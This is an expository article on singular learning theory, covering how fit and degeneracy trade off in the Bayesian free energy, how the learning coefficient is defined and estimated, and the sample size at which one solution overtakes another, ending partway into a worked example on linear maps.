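# How fit and degeneracy trade off in the Bayesian free energy, and how much data a general solution needs to win

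## Background: loss, posterior and degenerate solutions

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over more than two decades. Its central result is a formula for how much weight Bayesian learning gives to competing solutions as data accumulate. The weight depends mainly on how well a solution fits the data and how many nearby parameter settings fit almost as well. The relative importance of these two factors changes with the amount of data, so a solution that dominates after a thousand examples can have less weight than another after a million.

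### Models and loss

A parametrised model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting $w$ of a list of adjustable numbers. In a neural network those numbers are the weights, and $p(x|w)$ is the probability that the network assigns to an observation $x$ when its weights are $w$. For example, a small network that adds two digits has 100 possible inputs, and for each one it outputs a probability distribution over the 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18.

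The loss on one observation is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Putting 99% on the recorded answer costs 0.01 nats, putting 50% on it costs 0.69, and spreading the probability evenly over all 19 answers costs 2.94. Everything that follows rests on two averages of this quantity, which Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, defines as

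$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[-\log p(x|w)], \qquad L_n(w) = \frac{-\log p(x_1|w) - \dots - \log p(x_n|w)}{n}.$$

The population loss $L$ is the average loss over the true distribution that generates the data. Nobody can compute it in practice because that distribution is unknown. The empirical loss $L_n$ is the average loss over the $n$ training samples. For a fixed $w$, $L_n$ approaches $L$ as $n$ grows, with random error at any finite $n$.

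A network could solve the addition task by storing a table of remembered answers or by applying a rule that adds the digits. Suppose the table covers 60 of the 100 questions, and on the other 40 the network spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. If the training sample contains only questions from the table, both mechanisms have an empirical loss of 0.01 nats. If all 100 questions are equally likely under the true distribution, the population loss is 0.01 nats for the rule and 1.18 nats for the table.

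The rule is a general solution, a mechanism that also works on cases of the same family that are not in the training data. The table is a specialised solution, a mechanism or collection of circuits (groups of weights that each do one job) tied to particular training cases.

### Prior, posterior and marginal likelihood

Bayesian learning maintains a probability distribution over all values of $w$, rather than a single value, and updates it as samples arrive. The starting distribution is the prior, $\varphi(w)$. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) suggest picturing it as an independent bell curve for each weight, by analogy with the random initial weights engineers use when training a network.

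The likelihood of $w$ is the probability it gives to the whole sample. For independent samples this is a product of $n$ factors, equal to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior:

$$p(w|D_n) = \frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The exponent multiplies the loss by $n$, while the prior does not depend on $n$, so small differences in loss matter more as the data grows. If one setting is better than another by 0.01 nats per sample, ten samples multiply its posterior odds against the other by only about 1.1, but a thousand samples multiply them by about 22,000.

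The rescaling constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior. The free energy is minus its logarithm, $F_n = -\log Z_n$. Watanabe gives an identity in which one more sample raises the free energy, on average, by exactly the loss that the Bayesian prediction incurs on that sample. The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. The free energy is therefore a running total of prediction losses, starting from the first sample. Because this total includes the early losses, the model and prior with the lowest free energy need not be the ones that predict new data best, as Watanabe notes.

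"Learning" here means the change in the posterior as $n$ increases, as in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026). It involves no training steps and no path through the space of weights. Gradient descent, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts one setting of the weights to reduce the loss. Whether it favours the same solutions is a question for experiment as much as for theory.

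### Degenerate solutions

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, so its output is $abx$. The settings $(a, b) = (2, 3)$, $(1, 6)$ and $(12, 0.5)$ all multiply the input by 6. They are different points in parameter space but give the same function, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

Now suppose the quantity to be predicted is unrelated to $x$, so the correct multiplier is zero. With Gaussian noise, the population loss then exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to $a^2b^2$, which Levine (2026) uses in *Math for AI Safety* as a first example of a singular loss. This excess is zero wherever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, so the best settings form a cross made of the two axes. On the axis where $b = 0$, the second step multiplies the first step's output by zero, so $a$ can take any value. Large networks have the same kind of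 freedom. As Levine points out, when a layer multiplies the output of some hidden unit by zero everywhere, the weights that feed into that unit no longer affect the result and are free to vary.

Degeneracy is the existence of directions or surfaces in parameter space along which the loss does not change, or hardly changes. In the two-weight network, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ preserves the function at every setting, so this freedom gives no reason to prefer one solution over another. Degeneracy matters when some solutions have more of it than others. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives the example of a network with ten parameters. Near one low point, the loss might look like a sum of ten squares, which pins down every parameter. Near another, somewhat higher low point, it might look like a sum of only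 eight squares, which leaves two parameters free. The second solution fits less well but is more degenerate.

Classical statistics assumes there is no such degeneracy. Watanabe calls a problem regular if there is a single best parameter and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and singular otherwise. In the regular case, the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows around the best parameter as data accumulate. Singular problems are more common in machine learning. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) lists neural networks, mixture models and low-rank factorisations as examples, and Watanabe includes almost every model that extracts hidden structure from data.

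### Height and volume

The posterior probability of a region $U$ of parameter space is its share of the marginal likelihood:

$$p_n(U) = \frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

An integral can be large because the integrand has a high peak or because it stays fairly high over a large volume. When the integrand has a single strong peak, David MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* approximates the evidence by the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor", the ratio of the width of the posterior peak to the width of the prior. Suppose the prior is flat over a range of 10, and one solution has a peak of width 0.1 while another has a peak of width 1. Their Occam factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so even if the narrow solution makes the data five times as probable, the broad one has twice the posterior mass.

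MacKay also tested the evidence on a hundred real networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest error on new data, whereas the evidence tracked that error very closely. However, the evidence is a good guide only when the prior suits the problem. The agreement was much poorer when he forced all the weights to decay towards zero at the same rate during training, which amounts to using a badly matched prior.

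MacKay computed the width of a peak from the curvature of the log posterior at its top. Where the loss is exactly flat, the data contribute no curvature, and if the prior is also flat, the formula gives an infinite width. For degenerate solutions, we have to measure the volume itself.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ each range from $-1$ to $1$, with a flat prior. The fraction of this square that lies within 0.0001 of the minimum loss is about 0.008% for the regular bowl $a^2 + b^2$ and 5.6% for the toy loss $a^2b^2$. The second is some 700 times as large, although both losses have two parameters and the same minimum value. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent with which this volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and degeneracy enters Watanabe's free energy formula through $\lambda$.

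### Phases and the effect of more data

MacKay used the evidence to compare separate models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applies the same arithmetic to regions inside one model. It covers the parameter space with a finite number of regions, called phases, each with its own point of lowest population loss. The marginal likelihood of the whole network is the sum of the contributions from these phases. Because each contribution is an exponential of a quantity that grows with $n$, the largest is usually far larger than the others, so the phase with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls such regions "internal models" and describes Bayesian learning as selection between them as the dataset grows.

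In the addition network, the settings that implement the rule make up one phase and those that implement the 60-entry table make up another. A Bayesian phase transition occurs when, as $n$ grows, most of the posterior moves from one phase to another. This happens around a critical sample size, at which the two phases have equal free energy. Elliott and colleagues describe the posterior as jumping at such a point from one part of parameter space to another, whereas in the regular case it tightens steadily.

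More data moves the posterior towards the general rule if all 100 questions can come up, because the table has no entry for some of them and the rule therefore fits better by 1.17 nats per sample. If the data only include the 60 questions in the table, the two mechanisms fit equally well however much data there is, so fit no longer favours the rule.

If the answer key contains one misprint, the same every time, the table can store it like any other entry. The rule still gives the correct sum. If it spreads its remaining 1% of probability evenly over the other 18 answers, its loss on the misprinted question is about 7.5 nats each time. Its average loss over the 60 questions is then 0.13 nats, against 0.01 for the table. The specialised solution is therefore more accurate here, and the posterior will favour it if the sample is large enough.

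The comparison also depends on degeneracy, and neither mechanism is inherently more degenerate. A table with two entries may constrain fewer weights than a circuit that adds, a table with 60 entries may constrain many more, and the network's architecture affects both. Whether more data moves the posterior toward the general or the specialised solution depends on which fits better and which is more degenerate, and the labels "general" and "specialised" alone don't determine either.

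This matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, because mechanisms that agree on the training data can differ outside it, and, as Levine stresses, a held-out test from the same distribution cannot distinguish them. In the standard example, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and the error became apparent only when the coin was somewhere else. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that even where the intended behaviour fits the training data better than any other, a simpler and less faithful solution can have most of the posterior probability while the sample is small.

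## How degeneracy becomes a cost that grows as log n

As the data grow, a weight setting needs a smaller excess loss to keep an appreciable share of the posterior. The log n term in a solution's free energy therefore depends on how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. That rate can differ between solutions in the same network, even though they all have the same number of weights.

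### The volume law

Let $w^*$ be the best setting in a phase and let $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ be the excess loss of another setting in the same phase. Write $V(\varepsilon)$ for the prior probability of all settings in the phase with $K(w) < \varepsilon$. Watanabe found that, as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters $d$. Watanabe's original law covers a whole model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, applied it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. They point out that when $m = 1$, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

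Toy losses show where the exponents come from, with a flat prior from $-1$ to $1$ on each parameter. For $K = w^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, a fraction $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the range, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. For a sum of $d$ squares, these settings fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. Murfet's two low points, with ten and eight squares, have $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = 4$ respectively.

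For $K = a^2b^2$, the condition is $|ab| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $|a|$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, every value of $b$ qualifies. For larger $|a|$, a fraction $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/|a|$ of the values of $b$ qualifies. Adding these up over all $a$ gives

$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Each halving of $|a|$ between 1 and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ contributes the same area, and the logarithm counts the halvings.

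Most losses are not simple products of powers, but a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a change of coordinates can make them so. If $K$ becomes $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor proportional to $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$, then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the numbers $(h_j+1)/2k_j$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) works through a small neural network with three parameters and $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$. Substituting $c = ab(bu-1)$ turns this into $a^2b^4(1+u^2)$, with a volume factor of $|ab^2|$. The coordinate $a$ gives $(1+1)/2 = 1$ and $b$ gives $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$. The full calculation needs several overlapping sets of coordinates, and $3/4$ is the smallest value in any of them, so $\lambda = 3/4$, compared with $3/2$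 for a regular model with three parameters.

$\lambda$ also depends on the prior. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, states the general rule that $\lambda$ is below $d/2$ when the best setting is degenerate and the prior density there is positive. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice in statistics, is zero at degenerate points, and with it $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$.

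A solution with low $\lambda$ is easy for one particular model to implement, but the function it computes can still be complicated. To show this, Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1, whose output is $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w = 1$, where the model computes the identity, the error in the output grows in proportion to $1-w$, so the squared error is quadratic and $\lambda = 1/2$. Near $w = 0$, where it computes the lookup table, the error is proportional to $w^8$ and the squared error to $w^{16}$, so $\lambda = 1/16$. The lookup table therefore has a much lower $\lambda$ in this model than the identity function. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, because the weights of a real network work more like source code than like a setting that blends two ready-made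 functions. But they accept Joar Skalse's criticism that a preference for low $\lambda$ does not by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

### From volume to free energy

Suppose for the moment that the empirical loss equals the population loss. The marginal likelihood of a phase is then $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the integral of $e^{-nK(w)}$ over the prior. A setting with excess loss $1/n$ keeps 37% of the weight of the best setting, while one with excess loss $10/n$ keeps less than 0.005%. So the integral roughly equals the prior volume of the settings with $K$ below about $1/n$. More exactly,

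$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw = \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,V(t/n)\,dt \approx c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,\frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^{\lambda}}.$$

The equality is an integration by parts, and the approximation inserts the volume law with $\varepsilon = t/n$. The gamma function $\Gamma(\lambda+1)$ is a number that does not depend on $n$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the complexity cost:

$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n - \log\left(c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\right).$$

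Ten times as much data tightens the tolerance tenfold, which (for $m = 1$) divides the volume by $10^\lambda$ and adds $2.3\lambda$ nats to the cost. For the toy losses, the integral gives these costs in nats:

| Excess loss | λ | m | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 14.1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

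The degenerate model with two parameters costs less than the regular model with one, because of its multiplicity.

In a regular model $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so the penalty is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. This is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Levine explains it geometrically: the posterior occupies a ball of radius order $n^{-1/2}$, which has prior volume of order $n^{-d/2}$, so each parameter adds $\frac{1}{2}\log n$.

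The penalty for a singular model can grow much more slowly with $\log n$ than BIC assumes. Watanabe's 2012 paper includes a linear network that maps six inputs to six outputs through six hidden units. It has 72 weights, so the BIC penalty would be $36 \log n$. When the true map has rank 3, meaning that the outputs depend on only three combinations of the inputs, $\lambda$ is 17, so the penalty is about $17 \log n$. Most of this reduction applies to every solution, because any invertible mixing of the hidden units can be undone in the next layer. This freedom alone lowers the coefficient from 36 to 18 for a map of full rank, and only the further drop to 17 comes from the lower rank.

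### Watanabe's theorem

A real sample adds noise, because the posterior depends on $L_n$ rather than $L$. Watanabe's theorem shows that the noise leaves the logarithmic terms alone. If $w_0$ is a setting with the lowest population loss, then

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + C_n, \qquad C_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $C_n$ is the complexity cost, and $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows.

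The theorem needs some conditions. The parameters must lie in a closed, bounded region, and the prior must be suitably smooth. The other two conditions concern the log ratio $f(x,w) = \log p(x|w_0) - \log p(x|w)$, whose average over the true distribution is $K(w)$:

- **Analyticity.** As a function of $w$, the log ratio must equal its own power series near every point, which is what allows Hironaka's change of coordinates. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have kinks that violate this. Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that most of them can be relaxed case by case.
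- **Relatively finite variance.** Near the best settings, the average of $f^2$ must be at most a constant times the average of $f$.

The variance condition keeps the noise small for the settings that dominate the integral. Over $n$ samples, the log ratio adds up to $nK$ on average, with a standard deviation of at most a constant times $\sqrt{nK}$. In those settings $K$ is about $1/n$, so the mean and standard deviation are both of order one, and the noise affects only the remainder. The condition fails if two settings have equally low population loss but make different predictions. Their total losses on the sample then differ by about $\sqrt{n}$, which eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log n$.

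Watanabe shows that the variance condition holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly (the "realisable" case) or the problem is regular. When a singular model cannot represent that distribution, the condition can fail, and the free energy behaves differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume the condition for real data.

They also prove a local version, which gives the free energy of one phase by restricting the integral to a ball around a local minimum $w^*$. If the variance condition holds inside the ball and no equally good setting there is more degenerate than $w^*$, the same formula holds with $w^*$ in place of $w_0$ and the local values of $\lambda$ and $m$. This formula is used to compare two phases. However, a phase that fits worse than the best one cannot represent the truth exactly, so realisability does not guarantee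 its variance condition. Unless the phase is regular, the condition has to be assumed.

### What the remainder hides

The $O_p(1)$ term includes the constant $c$ from the volume law, which reflects the width of the valley around the solution. It also includes the effects of the prior density there and random variation in the sample. The term doesn't grow with $n$, but it can be large. In the regular case, according to Levine, the remainder converges to a constant minus half of a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. With 1,000 parameters, the random part averages $-500$ nats, while the logarithmic term at a million samples is about 6,900 nats.

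Making the flat prior on each weight ten times as wide adds 2.3 nats to the complexity penalty for every weight that the data determine, at any sample size. In a regular model, a hundredfold increase in data adds the same amount per weight. $\lambda$ determines how fast the penalty eventually grows, but non-logarithmic terms can still make the penalties of two solutions differ by many nats, even when $\lambda$ is known for both.

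A change of coordinates can also affect the constant $c$, but Lau and colleagues prove that it leaves $\lambda$ unchanged if it is smooth and invertible. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which $c$ absorbs. By contrast, rescaling the layers of a network can change some curvature-based measures of flatness.

### The error on new data

The same coefficient governs prediction, because the free energy is a running total of prediction losses. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ samples raises the first term of the formula by $L(w_0)$ on average, while the logarithmic cost rises by $\lambda\log\frac{n+1}{n}$, which is about $\lambda/n$. In the realisable case this gives

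$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\left(\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where the generalisation error $G_n$ is the excess loss of the Bayesian prediction over the true distribution, on fresh data from the same source. With $\lambda = 50$ and 10,000 samples, the expected error is about 0.005 nats per prediction. Adding up $\lambda/k$ for every sample size $k$ from 1 to $n$ gives roughly $\lambda\log n$, which recovers the complexity cost. If even the best setting is imperfect, its own excess loss remains, however much data there is.

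*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) stresses that complexity affects the free energy more than the prediction error. Complexity adds $\lambda\log n$ to the free energy of the whole sample, or $\lambda\log n/n$ per sample, but only $\lambda/n$ to the error on the next prediction. At a million samples, the per-sample term in the free energy is about 14 times the term in the prediction error. The posterior can therefore still favor a simple solution after a more complex one has begun to predict better.

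### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can carry out Hironaka's procedure by hand for a large network, but we can estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. We draw settings $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$ times the prior, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and a value below 1 makes the data count for less. The volume law implies that the average excess loss of these samples is about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so we can multiply the measured excess loss by $n\beta$ to estimate $\lambda$.

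Watanabe proved that this works at $\beta = 1/\log n$, where the average of $nL_n$ exceeds $nL_n(w_0)$ by $\lambda\log n$, with a random error of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. The excess therefore grows with $n$ faster than the error does. At $\beta = 1$, the typical excess in total loss is about $\lambda$ nats whatever the sample size, so the error never becomes negligible.

Lau and colleagues adapted the method to a single trained network with weights $w^*$:

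$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left[\,\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\right].$$

The sampler uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starting at $w^*$. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$, and adds Gaussian noise. The researcher discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at $w^*$, and multiplies the difference by $n/\log n$ to get the estimate. With a million data points, $n/\log n$ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.002 nats gives an estimate of 145. In a highly degenerate solution, the weights can move a long way before the loss rises that much.

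### Checks against known values

Watanabe tested a version of the method that compares two temperatures on the linear network with six inputs and six outputs, varying the number of hidden units from one to six. The true $\lambda$ ranged from 5.5 to 17. Over 100 datasets of 500 samples each, the average estimates were close to the true values, at 5.50 for 5.5, 13.44 for 13.5 and 16.53 for 17. Watanabe attributes the gaps to smaller terms in the formula, including the $\log\log n$ term where $m = 2$.

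The best test of $\lambda$ estimates for large networks is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. It can only compute linear functions, but its loss is highly degenerate, and Miki Aoyagi has derived its exact $\lambda$. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, built random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely matched the theory, both at the true weights and at weights found by ordinary training. The sampler diverged in some runs, so this result covers only the stable ones.

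Furman and Lau also tested the small-batch sampler on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The network's true $\lambda$ is unknown, so they compared the sampler with a slower, standard one that uses the whole dataset at every step. The two samplers' estimates agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. In another test, they multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and divided the next by the same constant, which leaves the function unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, although they had to set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling.

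As Furman and Lau say, none of this shows that the estimates are accurate for deep nonlinear networks, because nobody has derived the true values for them. When Lau and colleagues measured ResNet18, an image classifier, they relied on comparisons between training runs that used the same sampler settings.

Even with a good sampler, the estimate converges slowly. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, show that the error of several estimators shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from a thousand samples to a million reduces it by only about 30%. They fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 samples from a single Poisson distribution, for which $\lambda$ is exactly 0.75. Watanabe's method of two temperatures gave 0.78 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23, when the temperatures were close together. Moving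 the temperatures further apart reduced the standard deviation to 0.09, but moving them very far apart raised the average to 0.81. Takio and Suzuki's estimator, which replaces one of the two measurements with the loss of the Bayesian prediction on the training data, averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

### Where the estimator fails

The true $\lambda$ is always positive, but the estimate $\hat\lambda$ can be negative. According to Lau and colleagues, this can happen because training stopped somewhere other than a local minimum, or because the sampler moved into a region with lower loss than the starting point. In either case the average loss falls instead of rising. The first cause is a particular concern when researchers track $\hat\lambda$ during training, since there is no reason to expect an unfinished network to be at a minimum.

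The sampler settings can also bias the result without producing an obviously impossible number. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not get far enough from $w^*$ and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, sometimes until the calculation overflows. Stopping too early also gives a low estimate, and they warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate. The right settings differ between networks. For their largest linear networks, they used five times as many steps as for the smallest, each 1/25 the size.

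If the pull $\gamma$ is too weak, the sampler can leave the phase, and if it is too strong, the samples mostly reflect the pull and carry little information about the loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets $\gamma$ so that the sampler covers the whole valley around the solution without reaching neighbouring valleys. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong.

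Lau and colleagues show that their sampled average matches the free energy of the model with the pull included. They conjecture that the coefficient in this free energy equals the local $\lambda$ under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. Their experiments agree with this, but it has not been proved. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the pull, which it calls ad hoc, by estimating the local volume directly. That method needs few samples, whereas the Langevin sampler takes many passes through the data to settle. But it measures the volume at a chosen tolerance, not $\lambda$, which is the rate at which the volume shrinks.

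## The sample size at which one solution overtakes another

Take two solutions in the same network: a simple one, A, with the lower learning coefficient, and a more accurate one, B, with the lower loss. By the local formula, each has a free energy of roughly $nL + \lambda\log n + c$, where $c$ collects the terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$. Write $\Delta L = L_A - L_B$ for the loss that B saves on each sample, $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$ for its extra complexity, and $\Delta c = c_B - c_A$ for the gap between the constants. Then

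$$F_A - F_B = n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\log n - \Delta c.$$

This difference is the log of the posterior odds of B against A. It is zero at the critical sample size $n_{cr}$, where

$$n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c.$$

The left side is how much B reduces the total loss over the sample, and the right side is the penalty for B's complexity. The reduction grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalty only as $\log n$, so B eventually has the lower free energy.

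### Solving for n

If the constants are equal, the condition becomes $n/\log n = R$, where $R = \Delta\lambda/\Delta L$. We can solve this by guessing a value of $n$, computing $R\log n$, and using the result as the next guess. In Murfet's example, the two low points have $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = 4$. If the simpler one fits worse by 0.01 nats per sample, $R$ is 100. Starting from 100, we get 461, 613, 642 and 646, and the guesses settle at 647. Near the answer, each step divides the error by about $\log n_{cr}$, which is 6.5 here.

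There is also a closed form. The condition says that $\log n = n/R$, so $n = e^{n/R}$, which rearranges to

$$\left(-\frac{n}{R}\right)e^{-n/R} = -\frac{1}{R}.$$

The Lambert function $W$ is the inverse of $x e^x$, so $-n/R = W(-1/R)$. For $R$ above $e \approx 2.72$, the function has two real values at this point. The lower one, written $W_{-1}$, gives the critical sample size:

$$n_{cr} = -R\,W_{-1}(-1/R).$$

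The other value gives a crossing between $n = 1$ and $n = e$, which has no practical meaning because the free energy formula applies to large samples.

| R | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sample size | 4.5 | 36 | 647 | 9,118 | 116,671 |

The critical size grows somewhat faster than $R$, so halving the loss gap more than doubles the data that B needs.

When $R$ is below $e$, there is no crossing. As $n$ increases from 1, the ratio $n/\log n$ falls to a minimum of $e$ at $n = e$ and then rises, so it never equals $R$. A's lead over B, in nats, is $\Delta\lambda\log n - n\,\Delta L$. It is largest at $n = R$, where it equals $\Delta\lambda(\log R - 1)$. This maximum is 3.6 nats in Murfet's example. It is negative whenever $R$ is below $e$, which means that B's lower loss outweighs its greater complexity at every sample size.

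### Which solution wins

The same equation covers pairs in which B is not the better fit or not the more complex. With equal constants, and ignoring samples of one or two observations, the outcomes are:

| ΔL | Δλ | Crossing | Winner at small n | Winner at large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | if R is above e | A | B |
| positive | zero or negative | none | B | B |
| negative | zero or positive | none | A | A |
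| negative | negative | if R is above e | B | A |
| zero | positive | none | A | A |
| zero | negative | none | B | B |

Rows one and four describe the same situation with the labels exchanged. One solution can overtake the other only if one fits better and the other is more degenerate, and more data then always favours the better fit. If one solution both fits better and is more degenerate, it has the lower free energy at every sample size.

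If A and B have equal loss and make the same predictions, the odds of A against B are $n^{\Delta\lambda}e^{\Delta c}$. These odds grow as a power of $n$, whereas a loss gap makes them change exponentially. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, give coefficients for linear models that predict five outputs from three inputs through a map of limited rank. If the true map has rank 1, the rank-1 model has $\lambda = 3.5$ and the rank-2 model, which can represent the same map, has $\lambda = 4.5$. With a thousand samples, the odds in favour of the rank-1 model are about 1,000 to 1, apart from constants. BIC counts dimensions instead, which would give the rank-2 model a coefficient of 6 and make the odds about 30 million to 1. Drton and Plummer use this over-penalisation to explain why BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small.

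When two solutions have equal loss, one can overtake the other only because of the constant terms. If B has the higher $\lambda$ but a broader valley, so that $\Delta c$ is negative, the posterior favours B until $n = e^{-\Delta c/\Delta\lambda}$ and then shifts towards the simpler solution as data is added. For $\Delta\lambda = 0.5$, the crossing occurs at about 400 samples if $\Delta c = -3$ nats and at nearly 500 million if $\Delta c = -10$ nats.

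### Why some solutions never win

A network usually has more than two candidate solutions. With equal constants, dividing the free energy by $n$ shows that the winner minimises

$$L + \lambda\,\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

Each unit of $\lambda$ adds $(\log n)/n$ nats per sample to the free energy. This penalty is 0.046 at a hundred samples, 0.0069 at a thousand and 0.000014 at a million. More data therefore reduces the per-sample penalty for complexity while leaving the list of candidate solutions unchanged.

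We can plot each solution as a point, with $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis and $L$ on the vertical axis. For a given $n$, solutions with equal scores lie on a downward-sloping line, and the winner is the first point that such a line touches as it moves up from below. As $n$ grows, the line flattens and the winning point moves down and to the right. The winner is always a corner of the lower convex hull, the boundary a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points.

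Suppose A has $\lambda = 2$ and a loss of 1.00, B has $\lambda = 4$ and a loss of 0.97, and C has $\lambda = 6$ and a loss of 0.90. B is more accurate than A and simpler than C, but its loss is above 0.95, the value at $\lambda = 4$ on the straight line between them. B's score is therefore always worse than the average of A's and C's, so at every $n$ at least one of them beats it. C overtakes A at 215 samples. B comes closest to winning there, but its score is still 4.3 nats worse than both, and it holds less than 1% of the posterior.

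If B's loss were 0.93, it would lie below the line. It would then overtake A at 141 samples and lose the lead to C at 399.

Chen and colleagues derive the same constraint from successive transitions. When the constants are equal, the slope $\Delta L/\Delta\lambda$ must become gentler with each transition. They also distinguish a global transition, in which the leading phase changes, from a local one, in which any two phases swap places. In the example with a loss of 0.97, B overtakes A at 399 samples, but C is far ahead of both by then. Solving the equation for two solutions therefore gives the sample size at which they swap places, but we must compare them with all the others to tell whether either is leading.

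The hull rule is exact only when the constants are equal. Otherwise, a point slightly above the hull can win over some range of sample sizes if its valley is unusually broad, and a corner of the hull that barely protrudes may never win.

### A worked example: linear maps of increasing rank

Suppose ten outputs depend linearly on ten inputs, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 added to each output. The inputs are "whitened" (uncorrelated, each with variance 1). Any linear map splits into channels, each of which maps one combination of the inputs to one combination of the outputs. The strength of a channel is its singular value $s$, and the rank is the number of channels with non-zero strength. The best rank-$k$ model learns the $k$ strongest channels.

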